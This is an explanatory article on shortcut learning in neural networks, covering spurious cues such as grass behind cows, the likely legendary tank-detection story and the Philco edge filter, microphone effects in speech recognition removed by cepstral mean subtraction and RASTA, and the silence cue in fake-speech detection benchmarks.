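# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and the hand-made features and data used to prevent it

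## What a shortcut is and what feature engineering can do about it

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them in its training data. The model then makes mistakes where that cue is missing or accompanies a different answer. Most research on shortcut learning concerns neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In a classification task, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the word "cow". The network is not given a definition of a cow, so any rule that assigns the correct labels to the photographs reduces the error, and there is usually more than one such rule.

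Feature engineering is the older practice of using handwritten rules to compute a model's inputs from raw data. It limits the decision rules a model can learn, because the model cannot use information missing from its inputs. People have also tried to address shortcut learning by changing the training data, the trained model or the measure of error.

### Cows, grass and the vocabulary

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are heat- or motion-activated cameras placed in the wild to monitor animals. They found that classifiers trained on a handful of locations did poorly at new ones. Their paper also shows a picture that a recognition system labelled "Cow", "Pasture" and "Grass", with a confidence of 0.99 for each. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made the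 cow the field's stock example of a shortcut. A network may classify cows on grassland well but fail on a cow on a beach, and it may label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

The link between grass and the label "cow" is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the collected photographs but not everywhere the model will be used. The animal's appearance is the *core feature*, the property of the input that the designers meant the model to use. A *shortcut* is a decision rule based on the spurious correlation, such as answering "cow" whenever there is grass. It scores well on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. What counts as a core feature or a shortcut depends on the task. For someone mapping pastures, the grass would be the core feature and the cow the unreliable cue.

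*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from TU Darmstadt, divides spurious correlations by origin into world-induced and sampling-induced. The correlation between cows and grass is world-induced, because cows really do stand on grass more often than on sand. If one photographer who signs his pictures had supplied all the cows, the signature would also correlate with the label, but only because of how the dataset was collected. Fairer sampling would remove the signature correlation but not the grass one, since a perfectly random sample of the world's cows would still show mostly pasture. Collecting more data isn't enough either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities persist when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

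### Which test a rule passes

Whether anyone notices a shortcut depends on the test. An *in-distribution test* uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A *shifted test* uses data in which the suspected cue is absent, reversed or independent of the label. Researchers often call these "i.i.d." and "o.o.d." tests. Geirhos and colleagues use them to sort decision rules into nested sets, which they illustrate with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

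The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. Some of these rules fit the training set, and some of those fit nothing else. The rules that also pass the in-distribution test form a smaller set, which contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution. Only the intended solution also passes tests on shifted data.

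In the toy data, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore be used to sort the pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on these pictures. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once position no longer predicted the category, so it had used position. Three of the same researchers add in *Shortcuts*, published in The Gradient, that there was no reason to expect the network to use shape instead, because position and shape were equally valid solutions given the training set-up and the preference for shape is a human one.

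A common way to build a shifted test is to swap the cues between tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words. In training, task A goes with visual cue A and task B with cue B; the test swaps the cues. Besides successes, the researchers count the episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue points to. This second count helps distinguish shortcuts from other failures, since a robot that fumbles the correct task would also fail the test.

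### Clever Hans, overfitting and leakage

Many papers call the same fault "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

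Overfitting differs from shortcut learning, though both produce models that perform poorly in use. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones from the same source. Testing on held-out examples reveals this, within the statistical limits of a finite sample. But a model that identifies cows by the grass around them passes the same test, because the held-out cows stand on grass too.

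Leakage means that the training data contain information that won't be available at the time of prediction. For example, a model trained to predict whether a train will be late will score very well if the table includes a "minutes late" column, but it will be useless in practice because that column is still empty when the prediction is needed. Grass, by contrast, is just as visible when the model is used as it was in training, but its correlation with cows has changed. Deleting a leaking column therefore needs no further thought, while handling a cue like grass takes some judgement about where the model will be used.

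### Why training takes the easy cue

A model with two inputs can show how a shortcut arises. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature x1 always equals y. The cue x2 is +3 or −3, and its sign matches that of y in 90% of cases. The model computes a score, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and predicts y from its sign. Training minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·score)), which is large when the score has the wrong sign and close to zero when it has the right sign and a large magnitude. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the average loss falls as that weight changes.

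If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times half the average of y times the input. That average is 1 for x1 and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for x2. A step of size 1 therefore gives w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.2, a ratio of 1 to 2.4.

When y = +1, the score is 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1 if the cue agrees, which is right, and 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1 if it disagrees, which is wrong even though x1 gives the correct answer. Because the prediction always follows the cue, accuracy is 90% where the cue holds as in training, 50% where it is random and 10% where it is reversed. A model that used x1 alone would be 100% accurate on all three tests.

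How much the network relies on the cue depends largely on the cue's size. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, treat the same set-up in general form, with a cue of size B that agrees with the label with probability p. They show that the first step pushes the cue's weight along (2p − 1)B, so the cue contributes (2p − 1)B² to the score, against 1 for the core feature. With B = 3, the cue contributes more than the core feature once p exceeds about 0.56, which is barely better than chance. With B = 1, it never does. Cues can also be easy to learn because they are simple in form or strongly correlated with the label. These properties are covered by theorems such as those in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) and measurements such as those in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions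 of NTK* (2026).

Training for more than one step helps. The logistic loss gives the largest gradients on examples that the model still gets wrong. Once the model gets nine-tenths of the cases right by using the cue, the exceptions contribute a growing share of the gradient, and they raise w1 and lower w2. Here, x1 outweighs the cue after roughly a hundred steps of size 0.1, and the model passes all three tests from then on.

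The cue's weight settles at about 0.37, however, and its share of the total shrinks only because w1 grows. w1 grows very slowly, because the slope of the loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially as the score rises. The cue's weight is a twentieth of the core feature's after about 25,000 steps, and a fortieth only after nearly 40 million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that when the core feature looks the same in the ordinary cases and in the exceptions, the cue's share falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it falls more slowly the stronger the spurious correlation is. The remaining weight matters if the cue is ever stronger than it was in training. When that weight is a twentieth of the core feature's, a reversed cue of size greater than 20 still outweighs x1.

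Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for this effect in neural networks. They built a balanced set of images in which an added cue agreed with the label half the time, then duplicated the images where it agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although this added no new images, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

In the two-input example, infinite training would produce the right classifier. Gradient descent on a loss of this kind moves towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that get every training example right by a fixed margin, and here that classifier gives x2 a weight of zero. In real photographs, no single input cleanly indicates "cow", so a classifier has to build the core feature from many inputs. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on handwritten digits and small photographs,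 that the weights needed for this grow with the number of examples the classifier must separate. Using the cue for the majority, and the core feature only for the few exceptions, takes smaller weights overall. The max-margin classifier therefore relies on the cue, and training for longer does not fix this.

### Where a person can intervene

A *hand-engineered feature* is a quantity that a program computes from the raw input using a rule a person wrote. The learner receives it in place of the raw input or alongside it. According to The Gradient, such features were the prevalent method of image analysis until 2012, when a network with learned weights performed strongly on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Someone who suspects that a cue is a shortcut can intervene at several points, and writing features is one of them. The two-input model is small enough to show the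 effect of each intervention.

The most direct measure is to remove an input. In the toy model, deleting x2 gives a model that is right everywhere after a single step of training. This works only if nothing else in the data carries the same information. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, since the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. The equivalent in the toy model would be a third input that moves with x2, which the model would use instead once x2 was deleted.

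An engineer who cannot delete an input may be able to transform it. Dividing x2 by 3 makes the first step give weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8 instead of 1 to 2.4. The core feature then decides every case, although no information is lost. For images, the usual aim is *invariance*, which means that an output stays the same when some aspect of the input changes. If an object's orientation doesn't affect its category, an engineer can write features that are the same at every orientation.

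The third option is to change the data. If every example gets a copy with the same label and the sign of x2 flipped, the average of y times x2 becomes zero, so the first step leaves w2 at zero. This is an example of *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a cue no longer predicts the label, or so that rare situations are covered. For the cow, it means cutting out the animal and pasting it onto arbitrary backgrounds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this method along with masking the cue or painting over it. In the toy model, collecting more examples from the old source doesn't help, because the average stays at 2.4.

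Another option is to edit the model after training. In the toy case, this takes one line of code that sets w2 to zero. A large network has no single weight for "grass", so people look for the internal units that respond to the cue and prune them. The choice of architecture can also prevent a shortcut before training starts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the stars and moons example.

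One can also change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the cue does not appear in this formula, so nothing in it discourages the model from using the cue. Counting the exceptions nine times as heavily brings the initial push on w2 to zero, as the flipped twins do. Another option is to penalise the model for using the cue, for instance by adding a multiple of w2² to the loss. This penalty is flat at w2 = 0, so it has no effect in the first step and takes hold from the second. For networks, some researchers compute an *attribution map*, a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and penalise high scores on the background.

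All of these measures, in the forms above, require someone to already know what the cue is. In the toy model the cue is a named column, but in a collection of photographs a person first has to notice that the grass is a cue.

Some cues may be worth keeping. Ye and colleagues note that grass is useful context for recognising a cow, and they doubt that removing spurious correlations is a good strategy overall. The case for keeping a cue is strongest when the core feature is noisy. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a spurious feature, which is one that carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and carries none during deployment. (By that definition x2 above would not be spurious, because x1 already determines the label, yet the model still starts to use x2 in the first step of training.)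 Suppose that x1 were right only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to x2. The best rule on the training distribution would then be to follow x2, which scores 90%. Without x2, the model would score 80% on that distribution, and also 80% where x2 is random or reversed. The model that follows x2 is therefore better as long as x2 agrees with the label in more than 80% of the cases the model meets in use, but the training data cannot show whether it will.

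## Tanks in aerial photographs: a doubtful story and a real edge filter

The most familiar example of a shortcut is a story about tanks, which probably never happened as people tell it. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does well even on photographs held back from training (an in-distribution test), but it fails on a new set (a shifted test). Then someone notices that the network had only learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on sunny days and all the photographs of empty woods on cloudy ones, or the other way round.

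Engineers at Philco, an American electronics company, did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. They had thought about brightness in advance and described a filter that removes much of its influence.

### Where the story comes from

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions of the story told between the early 1990s and 2017, which differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the network has to tell tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that the two sets of pictures came from rolls of film developed differently, so one set was darker. In Blay Whitby's introductory book on AI, the tanks are photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network learns the angle of the shadows. A version from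 a lecture at Rice University is set in the Gulf War, where robot tanks fire wildly on overcast days. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network. In some versions, the network fails on held-out photographs from the original batch, which would be overfitting rather than a shortcut.

When people who tell the story cite a source, the citations usually lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI. He and Stuart Dreyfus told it in a 1992 article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In their version, the army photographs a wood without tanks on a cloudy day and the same wood with tanks on a sunny day, and the network learns to tell woods with shadows from woods without. The article calls this "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the study of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus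 repeated the story that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words. Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that the book left out the words "the legend of". Neither the article nor the book gives a source for the story.

Kaufman thought the story was probably made up. Nobody involved had ever come forward, and even the early tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he assumed the events could only have been five to ten years old in 1992. He withdrew that assumption in 2017, when a reader pointed him to the Philco work and he saw that people had been trying to recognise tanks much earlier.

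The best candidate for the story's origin is a meeting that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email. It took place about fifty years earlier in Los Angeles, where he had founded an image-processing company in the early 1960s. By his account, a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he didn't claim in the email that anyone ever checked.

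Branwen concludes that the story is an urban legend that grew out of this remark. On this account, the speaker was presenting the Philco work. People who repeated Fredkin's question turned it into a finding, and the Philco group never corrected them because the Army had classified its results.

The argument that the story is a legend is convincing, but the link to Philco is a guess. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and "random net" is an odd description of Philco's system, whose designers calculated its weights from statistics. The term would better suit the perceptron, an early learning machine with partly random wiring that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Fredkin could also have heard a different group. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) mentions a 1961 talk by Albert Murray of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory on using perceptrons to interpret photographs. *Final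 Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, from the CIA's declassified files, includes experiments on distinguishing tanks from background.

Branwen also argues that if some other military project were the origin, reports of it should have surfaced by now. O'Connor's research weakens that argument, because he found that the CIA's photographic interpretation centre had worked on the perceptron from 1963 to 1966, which nobody had published before. However, the limitation that the centre recorded in 1963 concerned the scale and orientation of images rather than weather. All such systems seemed to need "prenormalization", which meant standardizing both in every image before the machine processed it.

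### The system at Philco

The Philco group wanted a machine that would screen reconnaissance photographs so that human interpreters could ignore the empty ones. *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening* (Harley, Kanal and Randall, 1968) gives typical figures. A photograph covers 1,000 by 1,000 feet at a resolution of one foot, so it has a million picture elements. A window of 12 by 25 elements, about the size of a vehicle, moves over the picture one element at a time. At each position the machine checks for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, which adds up to six billion decisions per photograph. The group wanted at most one false alarm in 100 photographs, or fewer than two per trillion decisions.

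The recogniser consisted of threshold logic units, each of which multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that the units in the first layer each received one small patch of the image, and that the patches overlapped. Their outputs went to further layers of weighted units, which made the final decision. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), Kanal and Randall describe the first level as making "sub-decisions" about local areas, using functions designed from samples of the target and of other images.

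The group estimated the weights at every level with statistical formulas instead of training them iteratively. Harley, Kanal and Randall argued that when all the samples are available at once, repeated training can at best reach the result that a suitable formula gives directly. Using formulas does not prevent shortcuts. If the tank samples are brighter on average than the others, the weights will reflect that difference whether they come from training or from a formula that compares the two groups. Any protection had to come from the choice of photographs or from how the engineers processed them beforehand.

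In a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, the Philco group discussed correcting photographs for altitude and brightness, reducing objects to silhouettes, and applying a filter called the Laplacian. They wrote that the filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale as well as low-spatial frequencies" (gradual changes across the image). In an early study that SRI (2021) has since put online, the Stanford Research Institute similarly removed the shades of grey from aerial photographs and kept solid outlines.

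### The Laplacian on a small grid

The output of the Laplacian is a hand-engineered feature. In the simple form given by *Image Sharpening*, a page of laboratory notes, the rule is to multiply a pixel's value by 4 and subtract the values of the pixels above, below, left and right of it. Take a bright square object, with pixel values of 60, on darker ground with values of 20:

```
20  20  20  20  20
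20  60  60  60  20
20  60  60  60  20
20  60  60  60  20
20  20  20  20  20
```

The centre pixel has four neighbours of 60, so its output is 4 × 60 − 240 = 0. The pixel above it has three neighbours of 60 and one of 20, which gives 240 − 200 = 40. A corner of the object has two of each and gives 240 − 160 = 80. The outputs for the nine pixels of the object are therefore:

```
80  40  80
40   0  40
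80  40  80
```

The filter removes the object's interior and keeps its outline. Ground pixels, which all have the value 20, give −40 directly beside the object and 0 elsewhere. The filter also removes gradual shading. If brightness rises steadily from left to right, say from 10 to 20 to 30, the middle pixel gives 80 − (10 + 30 + 20 + 20) = 0.

Adding 100 to every pixel makes the ground 120 and the object 160. The corner still gives 640 − (160 + 160 + 120 + 120) = 80. Adding any constant to every pixel of any image leaves the result unchanged, because the rule adds the constant four times and subtracts it four times.

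Doubling every value doubles the contrast and also doubles every output of the filter. The ground becomes 40 and the object 120, so the corner gives 480 − (120 + 120 + 40 + 40) = 160. The claim that the Laplacian eliminates the "absolute brightness scale" is therefore true only in the sense that the filter is invariant to a constant added to every value.

The distinction matters for the tank story because stronger sunlight comes closer to multiplying the light from a scene than to adding a constant to it. One remedy is to take the logarithm of each pixel value before filtering. Doubling every pixel value then adds 1 to every base-2 logarithm, and the filter removes that constant.

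Kanal and Randall also turned their images into black and white, although Branwen finds their account of this step hard to follow. Whether contrast still mattered afterwards would depend on the cut-off they used. If a pixel counts as white whenever its filtered value is above zero, doubling the contrast doesn't change the black-and-white image. With a cut-off of 60, only the four corners of the object are white in the original, but all eight pixels of its outline are white after doubling. A classifier could then tell a high-contrast day from a low-contrast one by counting white pixels.

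### Shadows, terrain and texture

Fredkin's explanation relied on a difference in brightness between two pictures. The edge filter removes this difference if it is the same at every pixel and weakens it otherwise, because large even areas give zero at any brightness. Branwen therefore doubts that the Philco system could have learned overall brightness at all.

The Dreyfus version of the story concerns shadows, which the filter does not remove. Where sunlit ground with a value of 60 meets a shadow with a value of 20, the outputs on either side of a straight boundary are 40 and −40, the same as along the side of a tank. A wood on a sunny day would still produce many more edges than the same wood under cloud. Changes in brightness usually mark the boundaries of objects, as *Microscopy Primer* explains, so a filter meant to preserve outlines cannot discard all such changes.

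Terrain and texture also survive filtering. If the tanks all stood on ploughed land and the empty pictures showed meadows, a network could still use the furrows to tell the two sets apart. The filter can even strengthen a texture cue, because it enhances noise along with fine detail. A roll of film with coarser grain would stand out more after filtering than before.

The Philco group had to rely on the photographs themselves to exclude these cues. Branwen infers that the aircraft flew too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting was similar throughout and possibly controlled. If so, the photographs contained few weather differences for a detector to learn. The screening task was also a safeguard, because a detector that responded to a photograph's overall brightness would respond the same way at every window position and could not locate a vehicle.

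None of this shows that the method succeeded on test data that differed from its training data. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, but he was recalling a system he had designed, and the Army's decision is not a measurement of performance. Branwen found no mention of failure or of a field trial that could have exposed one. Branwen nevertheless writes in the introduction that the group "correctly constructed their training dataset", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

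### Whether it could happen to a modern network

Branwen also asked whether a 2017 network could make the mistake in the story, and judged it much less likely than in the 1960s. One reason is that engineers commonly standardise pixel values by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Doing this separately for each photograph cancels both the added constant and the doubled contrast in the example above, whereas the Laplacian cancels only the constant. If they use one average for the whole dataset, as is also common, a dark photograph remains darker than a bright one.

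Engineers also often brighten or darken the training pictures at random, a form of data augmentation that makes brightness a poor guide to the label. Convolutional networks tend to rely on edges and small shapes. Someone with only a few hundred tank photographs would normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which has useful edge detectors. Augmentation and this reliance on edges protect against a brightness shortcut, but they do little about a shadow one, because shadows have edges too.

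Branwen expects ordinary checks to catch whatever gets through. An attribution map for a tank photograph should highlight the tank, and a network that has learned only brightness cannot locate the tank. Henderson and Rothe tried this in 2017 on a widely used image classifier. Covering the treads in a picture of a tank affected the result, while covering the sky hardly did.

Branwen's documented cases of this failure include one from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher. His group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The student workers went through one box of specimens at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of such work even without knowing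 what might go wrong. His case supports Branwen's confidence in the checks, but it also shows that careful people can still make this mistake and that someone has to inspect the map to find it.

Branwen's boldest prediction is that general features will "overwhelm the shortcuts" as data and tasks increase. Large datasets combine pictures from many people, places and cameras, so a trick that works for one category should fail in others. As evidence, Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which the accuracy of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% on cars from another collection. Branwen stresses that none of the classifiers in the study fell to near zero. But those were older classifiers trained on modest datasets, so the result cannot show what happens as training grows. The claim about scale depends on later evidence, including tests of whether classifiers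 trained on far larger collections still favour texture over shape.

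## Speech recognition: removing the microphone from the signal

A microphone or telephone line alters every recording made through it. One handset may weaken high frequencies and another low ones. Suppose a bank trains a system to recognise customers by voice, and each customer records training samples on their own telephone. The telephone then predicts the customer as well as the voice does. A system that learns to recognise the telephones will score well on held-out recordings from the same telephones, but fail when a customer calls from someone else's phone.

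A change of microphone can cause errors even without a spurious correlation. If every training recording comes from the same microphone, a recogniser learns how words sound through it, and a different microphone shifts all the values. Hermansky and Morgan report in a 1990s patent, *Noise resistant auditory model for parametrization of speech*, that changing microphones between training and testing can multiply errors by two to ten. This isn't strictly a shortcut, because a microphone used for every training recording doesn't predict any label, but the same correction works for both problems.

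### From sound to cepstral coefficients

To compute the classical features, a program cuts the recording into overlapping frames about 20 milliseconds long, during which the mouth hardly moves. For each frame it computes the spectrum, which is the power at each frequency, and then adds up the power within a few dozen bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing separates low frequencies more finely. Engineers call this set of bands a mel filter bank, after the mel scale of perceived pitch. *Auditory model for parametrization of speech* (Hermansky, Morgan and Kohn, 1995) uses a similar scale to reduce the 200 sound measurements in a frame to the power in 18 bands.

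Next, the program takes the logarithm of the power in each band, then turns the logarithms into *cepstral coefficients* (the name comes from "spectrum" with its first four letters reversed). Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the logarithms, with weights that follow a cosine wave across the bands. Coefficients with slow waves measure broad tendencies, such as more power at low frequencies than at high ones, and those with faster waves measure finer variations. Engineers usually keep only the first dozen or so coefficients.

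The ripples they discard come largely from the voice's pitch. Speech scientists treat the voice as a source, such as the buzzing vocal cords, whose sound passes through a filter formed by the throat and mouth. According to *Speech Signal Representations*, a textbook chapter, telling speech sounds apart depends mostly on the filter, which gives the spectrum its broad shape. Hermansky and Pavel (1995), in *Psychophysics of Speech Engineering Systems*, called the mel cepstrum the dominant feature in speech recognition at the time. But a microphone is also a filter, and it changes the broad shape that the coefficients preserve.

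### Subtracting the average

Let X(t) be the power of the speech in one band at frame t, and let H be the factor by which the microphone multiplies power in that band. The recording then contains Y(t) = H·X(t). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Y(t) = log H + log X(t)

The term log H is the same in every frame, so the average of log Y(t) over the recording is log H plus the average of log X(t). Subtracting this average from each frame cancels log H, even if H is unknown, and leaves log X(t) minus its own average.

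Suppose the power in one band over four frames is 4, 16, 64 and 16. The base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 6 and 4, with an average of 4. A second microphone that passes about 2.83 times as much power in this band adds 1.5 to each logarithm, which gives 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 5.5, with an average of 5.5. A classifier could tell the two microphones apart by checking whether the average is above 4.75. Subtracting each sequence's average from its values turns both sequences into −2, 0, 2, 0.

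The same subtraction works on cepstral coefficients, where engineers call it *cepstral mean subtraction*. Each coefficient is a sum of the logarithms with fixed weights, so adding a constant to the logarithms adds a constant to each coefficient. Bishnu Atal of Bell Laboratories described the idea in a 1974 study of ten speakers, where he found cepstral coefficients better for identifying people than the other features he tried.

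### What the subtraction assumes and what it costs

The calculation works only if the microphone's effect stays fixed. If the speaker switched microphones after two frames, the recording would contain 2, 4, 7.5, 5.5. Subtracting the average of 4.75 would give −2.75, −0.75, 2.75, 0.75, and the switch would still affect these values.

Background noise causes a different problem, because it adds to the power instead of multiplying it. With steady noise of power 16, the powers in the example become 20, 32, 80 and 32, and their logarithms are about 4.3, 5, 6.3 and 5. Subtracting the mean of these logarithms leaves about −0.8, −0.2, 1.2 and −0.2. The highest and lowest values are half as far apart as they were without noise.

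The recording also has to be long enough for its average to reflect the microphone rather than the words. If someone held a single vowel steadily, the subtraction would leave only zeros, whichever vowel it was. Silence distorts the average too. Adding four silent frames with a value of 0 before the speech would lower the average from 4 to 2, and the speech would come out as 0, 2, 4, 2. Murveit, Butzberger and Weintraub point out in *Reduced Channel Dependence for Speech Recognition* that methods that rely on such averages need a way to tell speech from other sound.

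The subtraction also removes anything constant about the speaker. A person whose voice is stronger in this band could also produce the sequence 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, 5.5, and it would still become −2, 0, 2, 0. This usually helps word recognition, because differences between voices are another distraction. But in a system that has to identify the speaker, like Atal's, the subtraction removes some of the information the system needs along with the microphone's effect.

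### Filtering out slow changes

Averaging over a whole recording means waiting for it to end. RASTA, short for "relative spectral", avoids this by filtering the logarithm of each band's power as it arrives. It relies on the fact that a microphone's effect changes slowly or not at all, while speech changes several times a second. The version that Murveit and colleagues used in 1992 is

y(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) + 0.97·y(t−1)

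where x(t) is the logarithm at frame t and y(t) replaces it. A constant added by the microphone is present in both x(t) and x(t−1), so it cancels. If y starts at zero, both microphones in the example give 0, 2, 3.94, 1.82. The last term carries over most of the previous output, so that the effect of a change fades gradually instead of vanishing after one frame.

Hermansky and Morgan gave the standard account of RASTA in 1994. Their filter also removes very fast changes, which are mostly by-products of cutting speech into frames. They tried different filters on speech distorted by a changed channel. According to Hermansky and Pavel, the best one kept changes that happen about 1 to 12 times a second.

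In *Compensation for the effect of the communication channel in auditory-like analysis*, Hermansky, Morgan and colleagues (1991) reported "order-of-magnitude improvements in error rate" from the first tests of RASTA, which used spoken digits over a distorted telephone channel. Murveit and colleagues tested the idea with their own recogniser, passing telephone recordings of digits through a filter that was absent from its training data. The filter raised the standard system's word error rate from 3.2% to 13.9% for men and from 3.1% to 11.6% for women. With RASTA, the filter did not raise the error rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0% for men and from 2.1% to 1.9% for women.

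The effect of a real change of microphone was harder to remove. Murveit and colleagues recorded one person saying 352 words into two microphones at once. Switching to the unfamiliar microphone raised the standard system's errors from 13 to 31, and the RASTA system's from 12 to 17. RASTA was a clear improvement, but the test included only one speaker.

RASTA alone could not deal with noise. On recordings made at MIT with a desktop microphone, it raised the average error rate from 22.5% to 23.7%. Combined with a method that estimates the speech beneath the noise, it brought the rate down to 15.1%, close to the 12.9% for a microphone near the mouth. Hermansky, Morgan and Hirsch (1993), in *Recognition of speech in additive and convolutional noise*, instead replaced the logarithm with a function that is nearly linear for small values and nearly logarithmic for large ones. Filtering can then remove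 steady noise from the quiet parts of the spectrum and the microphone's effect from the loud parts. This worked about as well as training the recogniser on the same noise.

The method fails when echoes are strong, because they last longer than a frame and run one sound into the next. In *Recognizing Reverberant Speech with RASTA-PLP*, Kingsbury and Morgan measured a word error rate of 68.7% for the best RASTA system on speech from a very reverberant room. Training a recogniser on reverberant speech helped more, with an error rate of 50.3%, compared with 6.1% for human listeners.

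### Silence in fake-speech detection

Mean subtraction and RASTA remove what stays constant in a recording. They don't change the length of the silence before the speaker starts talking, which detectors of fake speech learned to use.

ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark for these detectors, combines genuine recordings with fakes that computers generated from text or converted from another voice. While training detectors on it, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed that the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021). Text-to-speech systems usually leave no silence there, and their developers often trim it from the training data. This difference in silence entered the data by accident, unlike the cues that researchers planted in audio classifiers in a 2026 experiment.

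Müller and colleagues first measured how well the cue alone distinguishes fake recordings from genuine ones. They trained a *bias-only model*, which is given only the suspected cue, here the number of seconds of silence before the speech. Its equal error rate on the test set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fakes.

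The team then trained full detectors on recordings with and without the silence. To remove it, they trimmed both ends of each recording where the sound was more than 40 decibels below the loudest part, or less than a ten-thousandth of its power. Three of the four networks received a spectrum with bands that widen with frequency, much like mel bands. The fourth, RawNet2, received the sound wave itself.

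| Network | Error rate, silence kept | Error rate, trained on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (ResNet) | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent (CNN) | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Once they could no longer learn from the silence, all four did worse than the bias-only model. When the researchers trained an LSTM on the original recordings and trimmed only the test set, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Giving the networks the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve them, presumably because they could already infer it.

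The length of the silence may not explain the whole increase. Silence in a recording also contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may imitate badly. Müller and colleagues consider these legitimate evidence of a fake, and trimming the silence removes them too. The microphone noise that a word recogniser should ignore can therefore be part of the core feature for a fake-speech detector.

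To make the test demanding, the benchmark's designers used thirteen methods to generate its fakes, only two of which reuse algorithms from the training set. But the difference in silence remained. On development data made with the same methods as the training data, trimming the silence raised the CNN's error rate only from 0.2% to 0.7%. On the test set, it raised the rate from 7.5% to 26.3%. This suggests that the network could recognise familiar generators by other traces and relied on silence for the unfamiliar ones.

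### What later studies did about the silence

Müller and colleagues proposed publishing a trimmed version of the dataset, or adding recordings until genuine and fake speech had similar silences. The cue was still present in the 2021 edition of ASVspoof, where their bias-only model had error rates of 19.9% and 17.4% on two tasks. The organisers included hidden test subsets with the non-speech parts removed. Elabid and Arar (2026) recount in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that the top systems did worse on these subsets, with a larger drop for speech generated from text than for converted voices.

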